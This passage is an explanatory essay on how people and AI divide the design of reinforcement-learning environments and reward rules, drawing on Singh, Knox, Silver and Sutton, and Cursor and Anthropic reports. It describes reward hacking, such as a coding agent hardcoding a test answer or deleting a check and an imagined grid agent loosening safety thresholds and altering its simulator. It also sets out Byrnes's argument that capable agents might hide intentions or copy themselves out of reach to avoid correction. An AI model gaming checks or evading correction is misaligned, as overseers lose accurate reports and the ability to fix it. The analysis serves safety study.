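# Division of labour between humans and AI in designing training environments and reward rules

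## The training loop and the parts someone has to design

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts in some setting, a scoring rule turns its behaviour into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Someone has to supply the goal, the setting and the scoring rule, but not demonstrations of the right behaviour, which learning by imitation would require.

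For decades, researchers applied the method mainly to games, robots and control problems. Its use on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, grew rapidly after OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that it was spreading to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

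Much of the work happens before any learning starts. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) says that people pick the problem, define the actions open to the system, decide what it can observe, write the reward and judge whether the result is fit to use. Defining the actions takes care, because too many slow learning and too few prevent good performance. Developers have since handed some of these jobs to language models. Which jobs they can sensibly hand over depends on what each contributes to the training loop.

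### One task, many attempts

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. For example, a designer (the person, firm or AI system that sets up the training) might give the agent a copy of an online shop's program with a fault that makes it charge too little for delivering heavy parcels. One test, a few lines of code that check whether the charge for a 30-kilogram parcel is £24, currently fails. The designer instructs the agent to fix the delivery charge.

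A task consists of that instruction, the starting copy of the program and a grader. The environment is the isolated computer on which the agent works, along with the commands it can give and their effects.

The agent now attempts the task. It opens some files, changes a few lines, runs the program, changes some more and stops. The grader runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This procedure for turning behaviour into a score is the reward rule.

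A single score gives little information about which steps were good, so the training software runs several attempts at the same task, each on a fresh copy. The attempts differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If three of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.375. In a family of methods now common for language models, the learning algorithm subtracts that average from each score, which leaves +0.625 for each pass and −0.375 for each failure. It then alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in the passing attempts slightly more probable and the steps in the failing ones slightly less. Over many tasks, this shifts the policy (the field's word for what a system does in each situation) towards whatever makes tests pass.

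If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the algorithm has no differences to learn from. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a commercial coding model in much this way. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks that each consist of a prompt and a codebase in an isolated container. The model made a group of attempts at each task, and Cursor updated the weights based on how good the solutions were. The reward covered brevity and sound engineering practice as well as correctness. Cursor added further rewards for good behaviour during training, when the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or doing everything through the terminal and neglecting its other tools.

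The update step involves choices too. Some versions of the algorithm divide each score by the spread of scores within the group. Cursor left this division out. If every attempt in a group is equally correct and the attempts differ only in a trivial respect, dividing by the tiny spread makes that difference count as much as the gap between working and broken code.

### The reward design problem

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, put the designer's problem in formal terms. Their own work concerns simulated robots, but the definition carries over to the coding agent without much strain. It has five parts:

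- I, an instruction, which states the intended behaviour in text, video or some other form.
- E, an environment: what the system can observe, the actions it can take and how the setting changes in response.
- R, a reward rule, which the designer picks from a set of possible ones.
- L, a learning algorithm, which takes an environment and a reward rule and returns a policy.
- S, a judge, which compares the behaviour of a finished policy with the instruction and gives it a number.

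The best reward rule is the R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I).

Training in the environment E with the reward rule R produces a policy, L(E, R). The judge S scores that policy against the instruction I. The expression selects the reward rule, among those under consideration, whose policy scores highest.

Comparing reward rules takes a lot of compute, because the only way to judge each rule is to train a policy with it. Lee and colleagues could do this in simulation. On their humanoid robot tasks, they went through five rounds of eight candidate rules, with a training run for each candidate. Composer 2 started from a model with about a trillion parameters, so forty full training runs to choose a reward rule would presumably be infeasible. Cursor instead amends the reward in the middle of a run, which looks like a substitute that needs less compute.

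The definition also fixes four of the five parts while the designer searches for the fifth, R. That suits a robotics laboratory with a ready-made simulator. In language-model training, the environments are also being built, often by the thousand, so the search for a good R happens alongside the search for a good E.

### Why the judge and the reward rule are different things

The reward rule repeatedly scores states or attempts during training, and its only purpose is to push the policy in a useful direction. The judge evaluates the final policy. The main reason to keep the two separate, rather than reward whatever the judge measures, comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), whose formulation Lee and colleagues built on. Singh and colleagues were thinking about animals. Evolution selects for fitness, but an animal learns from hunger, thirst and curiosity, none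 of which is the same as fitness.

Their experiment put a simple learning agent in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward rules, each assigning values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each rule, they measured how much fitness the agent accumulated over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

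The best reward rule penalised thirst, which the fitness measure ignored, and so did every other rule that beat the best fitness-based one. The best rule gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive values for not being hungry. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because rules that made relief from thirst too attractive produced agents that drank enough but ate too seldom.

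This is a toy example with a learner far simpler than a language model, but the effect also appears in larger systems. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes how OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota with only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. It learned about ten times more slowly than the version with a hand-tuned mix of signals from the game because winning, although it was the goal, came too rarely as a training signal.

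A reward rule may depart from the objective on purpose, to help a limited learner, or because the designer made a mistake. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) draws this contrast with the work of Singh and his co-authors, placing the limitation in the designer instead of the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one function for the designer's real preferences, which are too complex to specify exactly, and another for the proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards and the agent optimises instead. A helpful proxy and a mistaken one can look the same when written down, so the designer needs a judge that does not simply repeat the reward rule.

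Judges can be poor as well. One task in Lee and colleagues' study asks a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target, but the benchmark's built-in success test checks only whether the package arrives. Under reward rules from an earlier automated method, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Under an early rule from the study's own system, it leaned on the package with its torso, which achieved a perfect success rate but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Later revisions of the rule raised that score to 0.68. Another language model, GPT-4.1, produced the scores by watching videos of the robot and rating them on a five-point scale. Its ratings are better evidence than the success test of how the robot moved, but they are still an imperfect measure of what people wanted.

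For the coding agent, the objective is a shop that charges the right amount for delivery and a program that other engineers can still work on. The reward rule is that the tests pass. The judge might be an experienced engineer who reads the change, or a separate set of problems not used in training. Cursor built such a problem set from its own engineers' working sessions, with measures of code quality and the agent's behaviour, because it had found that scores on public coding benchmarks were only loosely related to usefulness.

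### Who supplies each part

The five letters can specify exactly what a developer has handed over. The table shows the usual supplier of each part in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Instruction (I) | Environment (E) | Reward rule (R) | Learning algorithm (L) | Judge (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game with fixed rules | Game rules | Game rules | Game rules | People | Game rules |
| Hand-written rewards in robotics | People | People | People | People | People |
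| Rewards written by a language model | People | People | Model | People | People and model |
| Environments written by a language model | People | Model | People | People | People |

Board games are the easy case, since the reward rule and the judge nearly coincide. According to Mathewson, Google DeepMind's researchers used a reward for Go of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Even so, it is not always clear when a game of Go is over or who has won, so the developers had to choose a set of rules that gives a computable score for any game.

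The third row follows Lee and colleagues, who used existing instructions or wrote their own, used existing simulators and kept the learning algorithm fixed while a language model wrote the reward code. There is less evidence for the fourth row. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the firm uses earlier versions of its model to automate the setup and verification of new training environments, but Cursor's staff still decide the mix of tasks and the extra rewards for good conduct. Other developers may divide the work differently. Where a model writes whole tasks, it may also write the graders, which would make the "People" entry under R in that row doubtful.

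### Reward hacking

The failing test in the shop's program expects a charge of £24 for a parcel of 30 kilograms. An agent can fix the faulty formula. It can also add a line that returns 24 whenever the weight is exactly 30 or, if the environment lets it edit the test file, delete the check. All three changes score 1, but after either of the last two, the program still undercharges for a parcel of 31 kilograms.

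This is reward hacking, which means scoring well under the reward rule without doing what its designers intended. A system can do it without malice or any awareness that it is cheating. The humanoid that threw its package was reward hacking. People who build coding tasks told Barber and Denain about other examples, such as looking up the solution online or opening later versions of the codebase that already contained the fix, which a careless designer had left on the machine.

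The learning algorithm uses only the score. If one of the three successful attempts in the group of eight passed by writing an exception for 30 kilograms, its steps receive the same +0.625 as those of the real repairs, and the algorithm makes them more probable to the same degree. An exception is often easier to find than a fault, so the share of such attempts may well grow from one round to the next while the average score rises. The grader cannot detect this because these attempts meet its criteria. To catch them, somebody has to read the change or run a check that the reward rule does not include.

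This matters more when more of a model's training runs on such scores, and that share has grown. Cursor used 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 for additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an existing open model, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for less than that. Scale AI, which sells training data to large developers and has an interest in the trend, said that more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

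In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that by spring of that year it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It also reported that environments which invite cheating, or which can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in the finished model. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

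## Choosing what people decide and what the system searches for

In the delivery-charge task, people decided what counted as success and left the agent to find the edits. They could have divided the work differently. A cautious designer might specify the new formula, leaving the agent only to put it in the right file. A more ambitious one might ask for a delivery service that customers like, and let the system work out the charges, the couriers and even how to measure whether customers like it.

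Giving the system more to search for lets it find solutions that people hadn't thought of, but also unwanted ways to score well. The main proposals for dividing decisions between people and the system differ mostly in how much people have to get right in advance.

### Learning what people want, then how to do it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. To show what to achieve, people compare pairs of attempts and pick the better one, so they don't have to demonstrate the task or write a formula for success. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict people's choices and then scores new attempts in their place. The system learns how to achieve the goal through reinforcement learning, which searches for a policy that the reward model scores highly.

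The argument for this split is that judging is often easier than doing. Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. But they can't read ten thousand drafts, so Leike and colleagues suggest using the same method to train systems that help them judge, for example by summarising the plot or checking the flow of the prose.

The policy is trained to score highly on a reward model that only approximates human judgement. As training goes on, the policy's attempts may look less and less like the ones people compared, making the reward model's predictions less reliable. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps, but training still optimises the policy for the current score rather than for human judgement itself.

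### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others, drops that last assumption. The system treats the reward rule it receives as evidence about the objective. It assumes that the designer picked a rule that works well in the environments the designer had in mind, and it reasons backwards from there with Bayes' rule:

P(r | r̂, E) ∝ P(r̂ | r, E) × P(r).

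Here r is a candidate for the true objective, r̂ is the stated reward rule and E is the environment the designer wrote it for. P(r) is how plausible r was beforehand. P(r̂ | r, E) is higher when a policy trained on r̂ in E would do well under r. Many candidates usually remain plausible, so a cautious system chooses actions that are acceptable under all of them. In the paper's grid-world example, the designer had considered grass and dirt paths but not lava. When lava appeared, the stated reward was no evidence that crossing it was fine, so the cautious agent went around it.

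The same reasoning would help in the online shop. Suppose the designer wrote "all tests pass" while picturing an agent that could not edit the tests. The rule then works equally well whether the designer cares about correct charges or only about passing tests, so it is not evidence that editing the tests is acceptable once the agent can do so. Repairing the formula satisfies both possible goals.

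The drawback is caution about everything unfamiliar, good or bad. The calculation over possible objectives is also hard to carry out for a system as large as a language model.

Assistance games extend the idea from a single stated rule to continuing interaction between a person and a machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which both are rewarded according to the person's preferences, but the machine doesn't know those preferences at the start. It can therefore do better by watching the person, asking questions and accepting correction.

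Suppose, for example, a machine estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the plan and the person vetoes it whenever it is bad, the average rises to 7. The machine calculates this gain only because it is uncertain. If it put the chance of a good outcome at 100%, rightly or wrongly, it would calculate no benefit from a veto. Proposing the plan would be worse than acting at once if the person decided wrongly more than about 39% of the time.

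### A broad goal and an adaptable reward

Relying on people's judgement also limits what the system can discover. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton make this their main complaint about current training. Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent trained on such ratings can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues.

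They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals from the consequences of an action. People can still supply them. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded signal, but an expert who rates the recipe without tasting the cake does not. Other examples are exam results, energy consumption and carbon dioxide measurements.

A single signal of this kind would poorly guide an assistant that must serve whatever goal its user has. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number, the reward. The user states a broad goal, the network selects and combines measured signals to match it, and the user's later feedback adjusts the network.

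In their example, a user says "improve my fitness", and the network might return a function of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. They don't work the example through, so the numbers here are invented to show how the two levels interact. Suppose the network starts with weights of 0.6 on steps, 0.2 on sleep and 0.2 on resting heart rate, and the agent is comparing two plans. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

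| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Score at first | Score after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long evening walks | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Short morning walks | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

At the lower level, the agent tries out recommendations and learns that long evening walks score best. After a few weeks, the user reports that she is always tired. The upper level then searches for a reward that would lead to better reports, and moves the weights to 0.2 on steps and 0.6 on sleep. The agent now favours short morning walks. The user never mentioned mornings and didn't have to know that sleep was the problem. Her one complaint redirected a search through weeks of measurements, which is roughly what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

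They also present this as a safety feature. If an agent's reward is wrong, people can correct it step by step, much as they change targets for one another when somebody games them. An agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern, well before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that learning from physical experience takes time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone over long periods.

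The arrangement weakens one safeguard because training optimises the user's reports, which could otherwise have provided an independent check on the finished policy. Silver and Sutton point out that human feedback could count as the agent's single overall reward. An assistant could then score well at the upper level by flattering its user, or by asking for ratings only when she was cheerful, without making her any fitter.

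### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who works on this kind of reinforcement-learning agent, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents could become extremely capable. But he thinks their plan for steering the agents would fail.

Suppose the network can build a reward by combining 100 measured signals in any proportion. Byrnes argues that a capable enough agent could score highly on every such reward with some strategy that people would hate. A reward for fitness, for example, could favour forcing the user to exercise under threat. If all the available rewards are bad in this way, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help much.

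User feedback is supposed to catch such cases. Byrnes accepts that developers can watch an agent misbehave, edit the reward and train again, and he expects this to keep working for a good while. He worries about agents that plan well enough to anticipate the edit. Such an agent would see a correction as an obstacle to its current goal, and might hide its intentions or copy itself somewhere out of reach. Even if the reward is right, the agent plans with a learned estimate of what is good. That estimate can be wrong in a new situation, and the reward corrects it only after the agent has acted.

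Byrnes does not apply this argument in full to current language models. They take most of their behaviour from human writing, so he thinks their apparent kindness is some evidence of real kindness. An agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward would lack that basis in human writing. He was still arguing this when the podcast host Shapira interviewed him again in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*.

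This argument is about systems that don't exist yet. The claim most open to challenge is that every available reward is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples and general considerations. He suspects that a reward that includes something like human social instincts could work, but says that nobody knows how to write one.

Several readers pushed back in the discussion that followed. One asked whether developers would have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, and so would develop the tools along the way. Byrnes replied that companies probably would fix the cheating seen in models such as OpenAI's o3, because the feedback they need is easy to get. He was concerned about agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part. Another reader thought patches would hold in every situation that developers test and then fail in more extreme ones. The disagreement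 seems to be about whether a patch's success in tested situations is evidence that it will work outside them.

Another reader suggested that training might produce a loose collection of habits instead of a planner that pursues reward. Byrnes answered that an agent could do the same harm without thinking about its reward. When someone asked what would happen if the world changed faster than people could edit the reward, he said he had no plan to propose. The questioner was concerned about whether mistakes could be reversed, and argued that people can leave the future to the next generation with some confidence because later generations have so far been able to repair earlier mistakes.

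### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to build such a system. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026). His stated goal is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*).

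Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* gives an investor's description of the method. The system would learn without pre-training or imitation, from the consequences of its own actions in "a world built to teach it". If that description is accurate, the system would lack what language models inherit from humans, which Byrnes finds mildly reassuring. People would shape it almost entirely through the world they build and the rewards they put there.

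Ineffable may also use AI to design its learning algorithm. Its new head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of this research. Kahn reports nothing from the company about safety or who will choose the rewards. The company confirmed the hires and declined to comment further.

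### When people care about the route

All these proposals work best when people can say what result they want and leave the method open, but people often care about the method too. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as a reward for an assistant that teaches Spanish. The assistant could raise a student's marks by teaching her well, drilling her on past papers until midnight or getting hold of the exam questions, and her marks might be the same in each case. People may not think to forbid stealing the exam paper, because few expect a tutor to consider it.

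A designer can respond by scoring the steps of an attempt as well as its result. A reward model can evaluate every step, and people can mark down the ones they dislike. This works for steps that people see and understand, but no list of unacceptable methods is complete, and a wide search is good at finding the ones that nobody listed. With steps scored too, the goal and the means are separate only in that one part of the system evaluates and another searches, and the evaluating part has to contain much of what people think about means.

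*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls reward rules "consequentialist" if they score outcomes and "deontological" if they score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate a person. Scoring actions keeps the search close to methods people already accept. But it gives up the main attraction of a wide search, since nobody could reward the right steps towards a cure for cancer without already knowing them.

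The paper illustrates the danger with an imagined coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The designers reward it for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Most grid engineers would presumably refuse to do either, whatever the effect on outages. The designers can write a rule against each trick once somebody notices it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

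### How much would designers have to specify?

The same paper tries to put a number on that difficulty. Its model is generous to the idea of a clean separation, because it assumes that the designer cares only about outcomes and not at all about how they come about. An outcome can be a whole future history of prompts, data and logs, so some methods leave traces that count. The model uses these quantities:

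- r*, the designer's true preferences over outcomes.
- r̂, the proxy, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.
- V₀, the true value that the best policy achieves when nobody has used any information about the environment or the preferences to choose it. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but harmless.
- V̄, the true value that results when a fully informed agent maximises the best reward rule chosen without any information about the preferences, and σ̄, the spread of that value.
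- V†, a safety threshold between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Anything below it counts as a catastrophe.
- p, the attainability. This is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain.

The main theorem says that if the agent's expected true value is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the preferences and the proxy, which is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about what the designer wants. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. It grows as arbitrary goals become more disastrous, and it roughly tracks the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p accounts for the fact that this outcome may be impossible, in which case the proxy must contain enough information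 to identify further safe outcomes until one is found that the agent can bring about.

For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If each exact outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, the proxy then needs about 4 billion bits. A person who chooses between two attempts supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. The paper's guess for a coding agent is far higher, at perhaps terabytes for one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

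These figures depend on strong assumptions. The agent must know its environment and find the policy that is exactly best for the proxy. The designer's preferences must be independent of which outcomes are attainable, and the value of one outcome must be independent of the value of any other. This last assumption is plainly untrue of people, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others.

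A second theorem relaxes this last assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, and p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. The paper argues that p stays tiny, but its proof assumes that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, which I think is doubtful.

A capable agent could nearly always reach a group of outcomes as broad as "every customer pays the right delivery charge", so p would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink to a few bits. A defender of the theorem could reply that this group includes outcomes in which the agent read customers' private messages, so people don't value all its members equally. The number of bits required depends largely on how finely human preferences distinguish between outcomes, which the theorems take as given.

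The result also covers only a proxy that stays fixed. Assistance games and Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme both keep learning from the user, so the result does not directly refute either. The paper recommends more work on this kind of learning. A designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and gather evidence about preferences from its surroundings. Whether this would avert catastrophe is an open question. It is also unclear whether the result applies to a model whose weights no longer change after training, since such a model may not be maximising anything.

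A third theorem is more encouraging. It replaces the perfect maximiser with an agent that chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the agent close to that harmless starting point, and a large one lets it chase the proxy. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than V₀, provided that some of those starting policies are better than others. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. Developers do something similar when they penalise a language model for drifting far from its original version, or stop training early. The theorem proves only that a good setting exists, so a designer still has to find it.

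### When a wide search makes sense

A wide search is easiest to justify when somebody can check the result reliably and the check covers nearly everything people care about. Formal mathematics comes close to meeting both conditions. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. An odd route to a proof does no harm if the checker is sound and somebody has stated the theorem correctly. The Spanish exam is also easy to mark, but the mark doesn't cover most of what could go wrong.

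Developers can let a system search more freely when its errors are reversible, even if the check is imperfect. The coding agent works on a fresh copy of the shop's program, so developers can throw away a bad attempt and lose only some computing time. They can let the agent search widely and still have an engineer read the change before it reaches customers. On a live energy grid, the first bad attempt might cause a blackout. Given Byrnes's argument, an error counts as reversible only if the agent can't prevent people from reversing it.

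Goals also need to stay the same for as long as the search runs. The rules of Go won't change during training, so a designer can fix the reward and let the system search without further input. But a person's idea of fitness may change after an injury or a new baby, and an agent that has spent months optimising for the old idea could be very good at pursuing a goal the person no longer has. When a goal may change like this, the system needs frequent feedback and should commit to a goal only for short periods.

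A designer can narrow a search without dictating every step by removing dangerous actions, keeping the policy close to one that people already trust, or requiring approval before anything irreversible. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, instead shortens the horizon by rewarding an agent for the immediate result of each step plus an overseer's opinion of where that step leads. The agent therefore gains nothing from a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Byrnes considers this too limiting for the most capable systems, but it may be about right for the fitness assistant. A doctor could approve a range of exercise plans, the agent could search within that range for a week or two at a time, and the user could change her mind in between.

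## Turning an objective into a reward rule by hand

People have traditionally written reward rules by hand. For example, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated walking robot in a common set of test problems earns reward for staying up and moving forward, and loses some for the effort it uses.

The designer lists the outcomes people care about, chooses which to measure, gives each a weight, trains a system and checks its behaviour. If the behaviour is wrong, the designer returns to an earlier step. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recommends roughly this order in a lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, although he says the field has no established best practices yet. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns the steps before training into a procedure intended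 for non-experts.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose the online shop wants a system to drive its delivery vans. The owner's first list of objectives might be to avoid traffic, take short routes and brake gently. Under the framework, the designer asks why each of these matters, and keeps asking until there is no more basic reason. Avoiding traffic saves time. Short routes save time and fuel, and gentle braking saves fuel and protects the parcels. The owner therefore cares about time, fuel and intact parcels, and the designer finds a measurable variable for each.

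Some variables cost more to measure than others, and many overlap. In the framework's second step, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and looks for the cheapest set of variables that accounts for everything on the list. The measurement costs here are invented.

| Variable | Cost of measuring | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Route length | 1 | None |
| Hard braking | 1 | None |
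| Delivery time | 2 | Route length |
| Fuel used | 3 | Route length, hard braking |
| Damaged parcels | 5 | Hard braking |

A variable counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. Measuring the last three variables directly would cost 10, while measuring route length and hard braking covers all three for 2. If a braking sensor cost 9 instead of 1, the cheapest choice would be to measure route length, fuel and damaged parcels, for a total of 9.

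Larger graphs need an algorithm. Shi and Knox convert the graph into a network of pipes. Each variable becomes a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and each arrow becomes a pipe with unlimited capacity. Water enters at the variables with no causes and leaves at the outcomes the owner cares about. A set of variables is a valid cover exactly when cutting its pipes stops all the flow, so the lowest-cost cover is the lowest-cost cut. Efficient algorithms for finding that cut have existed for decades. When costs or causes are unclear, the designer can start with a reasonable set and replace high-cost variables with their lower-cost causes one at a time.

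Scoring only distance and hard braking reduces the measuring needed, but it works only if the graph is right. A van that never leaves the depot covers no distance and never brakes hard, so it gets a perfect score on both. The graph has no arrow from "leaves the depot" to delivery time, because human drivers always leave. Measuring delivery time directly would reveal the problem, as long as undelivered parcels count as late.

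Shi and Knox suggest using several different measures when a system might game one of them, so that it can do well on all of them only by behaving roughly as intended. This conflicts with the framework's cover step, which removes measures that look redundant, because those may be the ones that would have revealed the gaming. A designer could leave the extra measures out of the reward but still record them to check the finished policy.

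### Setting the weights

The reward is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a measured outcome and each w is its weight. Suppose the owner keeps only delivery time and damaged parcels. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best, so the designer needs to know how many extra minutes of delivery time the owner would accept to avoid one damaged parcel.

If the most extra time the owner would accept on a round to save one parcel is between 0 and 64 minutes, the designer can first ask whether the owner would accept 32. If the owner says yes, the range narrows to 32 to 64 minutes, and the next question uses 48. Six answers narrow the range to one minute.

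With more variables, the possible weights fill a region in several dimensions, and each answer cuts away the part that conflicts with it. Shi and Knox use existing optimisation methods to place each cut near the middle of what is left. The number of questions then grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, and only with the logarithm of the precision required. The questions use hypothetical delivery rounds, so nobody has to drive them.

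The answers can never conflict, because each question splits the remaining region in two and either answer leaves some weights possible. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but the answers would be consistent even if the owner chose them at random. One careless answer early on can exclude the right weights for good, and the designer won't find out without repeating some questions. The paper contains proofs and algorithms but no experiments, so it is unclear how well people would handle the questions.

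### Adding up whole attempts

Before training, the designer can test the weights on a few imagined attempts. Knox suggests taking two attempts whose ranking everyone would agree on, adding up the reward for each and checking that the totals give the same ranking. Suppose a car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for crashing, for a total of +3. A car that stays parked gets 0, so the rule rewards the crash more than staying parked.

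Experts make this mistake in published work. Of the nine published reward rules for self-driving cars that Knox and his colleagues could test this way, seven ranked a drive that crashed halfway above staying parked.

A rule can also rank outcomes correctly when each is certain and still get risk wrong. In another of Knox's examples, arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 4 per drive, so it scores higher than a parked car. Driving keeps scoring higher until one drive in six ends in a crash, a rate few car owners would accept.

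### Trial and error in practice

Most designers seem to write a plausible rule, train with it, watch the result and adjust. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), led by Knox, gathered first-hand accounts of how the reward rules in eight driving papers were designed, and all eight had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports that 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners had used it for their latest reward rule. These samples are small and come from overlapping groups of researchers, but nothing suggests that the practice is unusual.

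Booth and colleagues studied the results of trial and error using a version of the grid world from Singh, Lewis and Barto, in which an agent must drink before it can eat. The true measure of success was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry. As in the original, a reward rule consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

They first trained agents on 5,196 such rules with a simple learning algorithm, then repeated this with different settings. A rule's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. When they changed only the discount, which controls how much future rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. One rule led to a total success score of 5,000 to 20,000 with the first discount and 87,000 to 102,000 with the second.

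They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Each participant chose a reward rule, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents each received a $10 bonus. The available algorithms could learn from a rule that rewarded the agent only for not being hungry, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties.

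Booth and colleagues tested each submitted rule by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy also maximised the time without hunger. 83% of the rules passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners.

The interviews suggest why. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a reward to match. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each number looks sensible, but the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. An agent that stays at the water and drinks collects 0.3 on every step, whereas walking to the food risks many steps at −1, so the best policy under this rule is never to eat. Only about 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up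 over time.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants in one part of the analysis overfitted their rules, tuning them to a particular algorithm. This finding is harder to interpret because a participant counted as overfitting if any rule they had tried earlier did much better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms, even if they had chosen a different algorithm or settings. A firm that always trains the same way may be happy with a rule that works only in that set-up, though it should expect to revisit the rule when the set-up changes. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn.

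### The boat race

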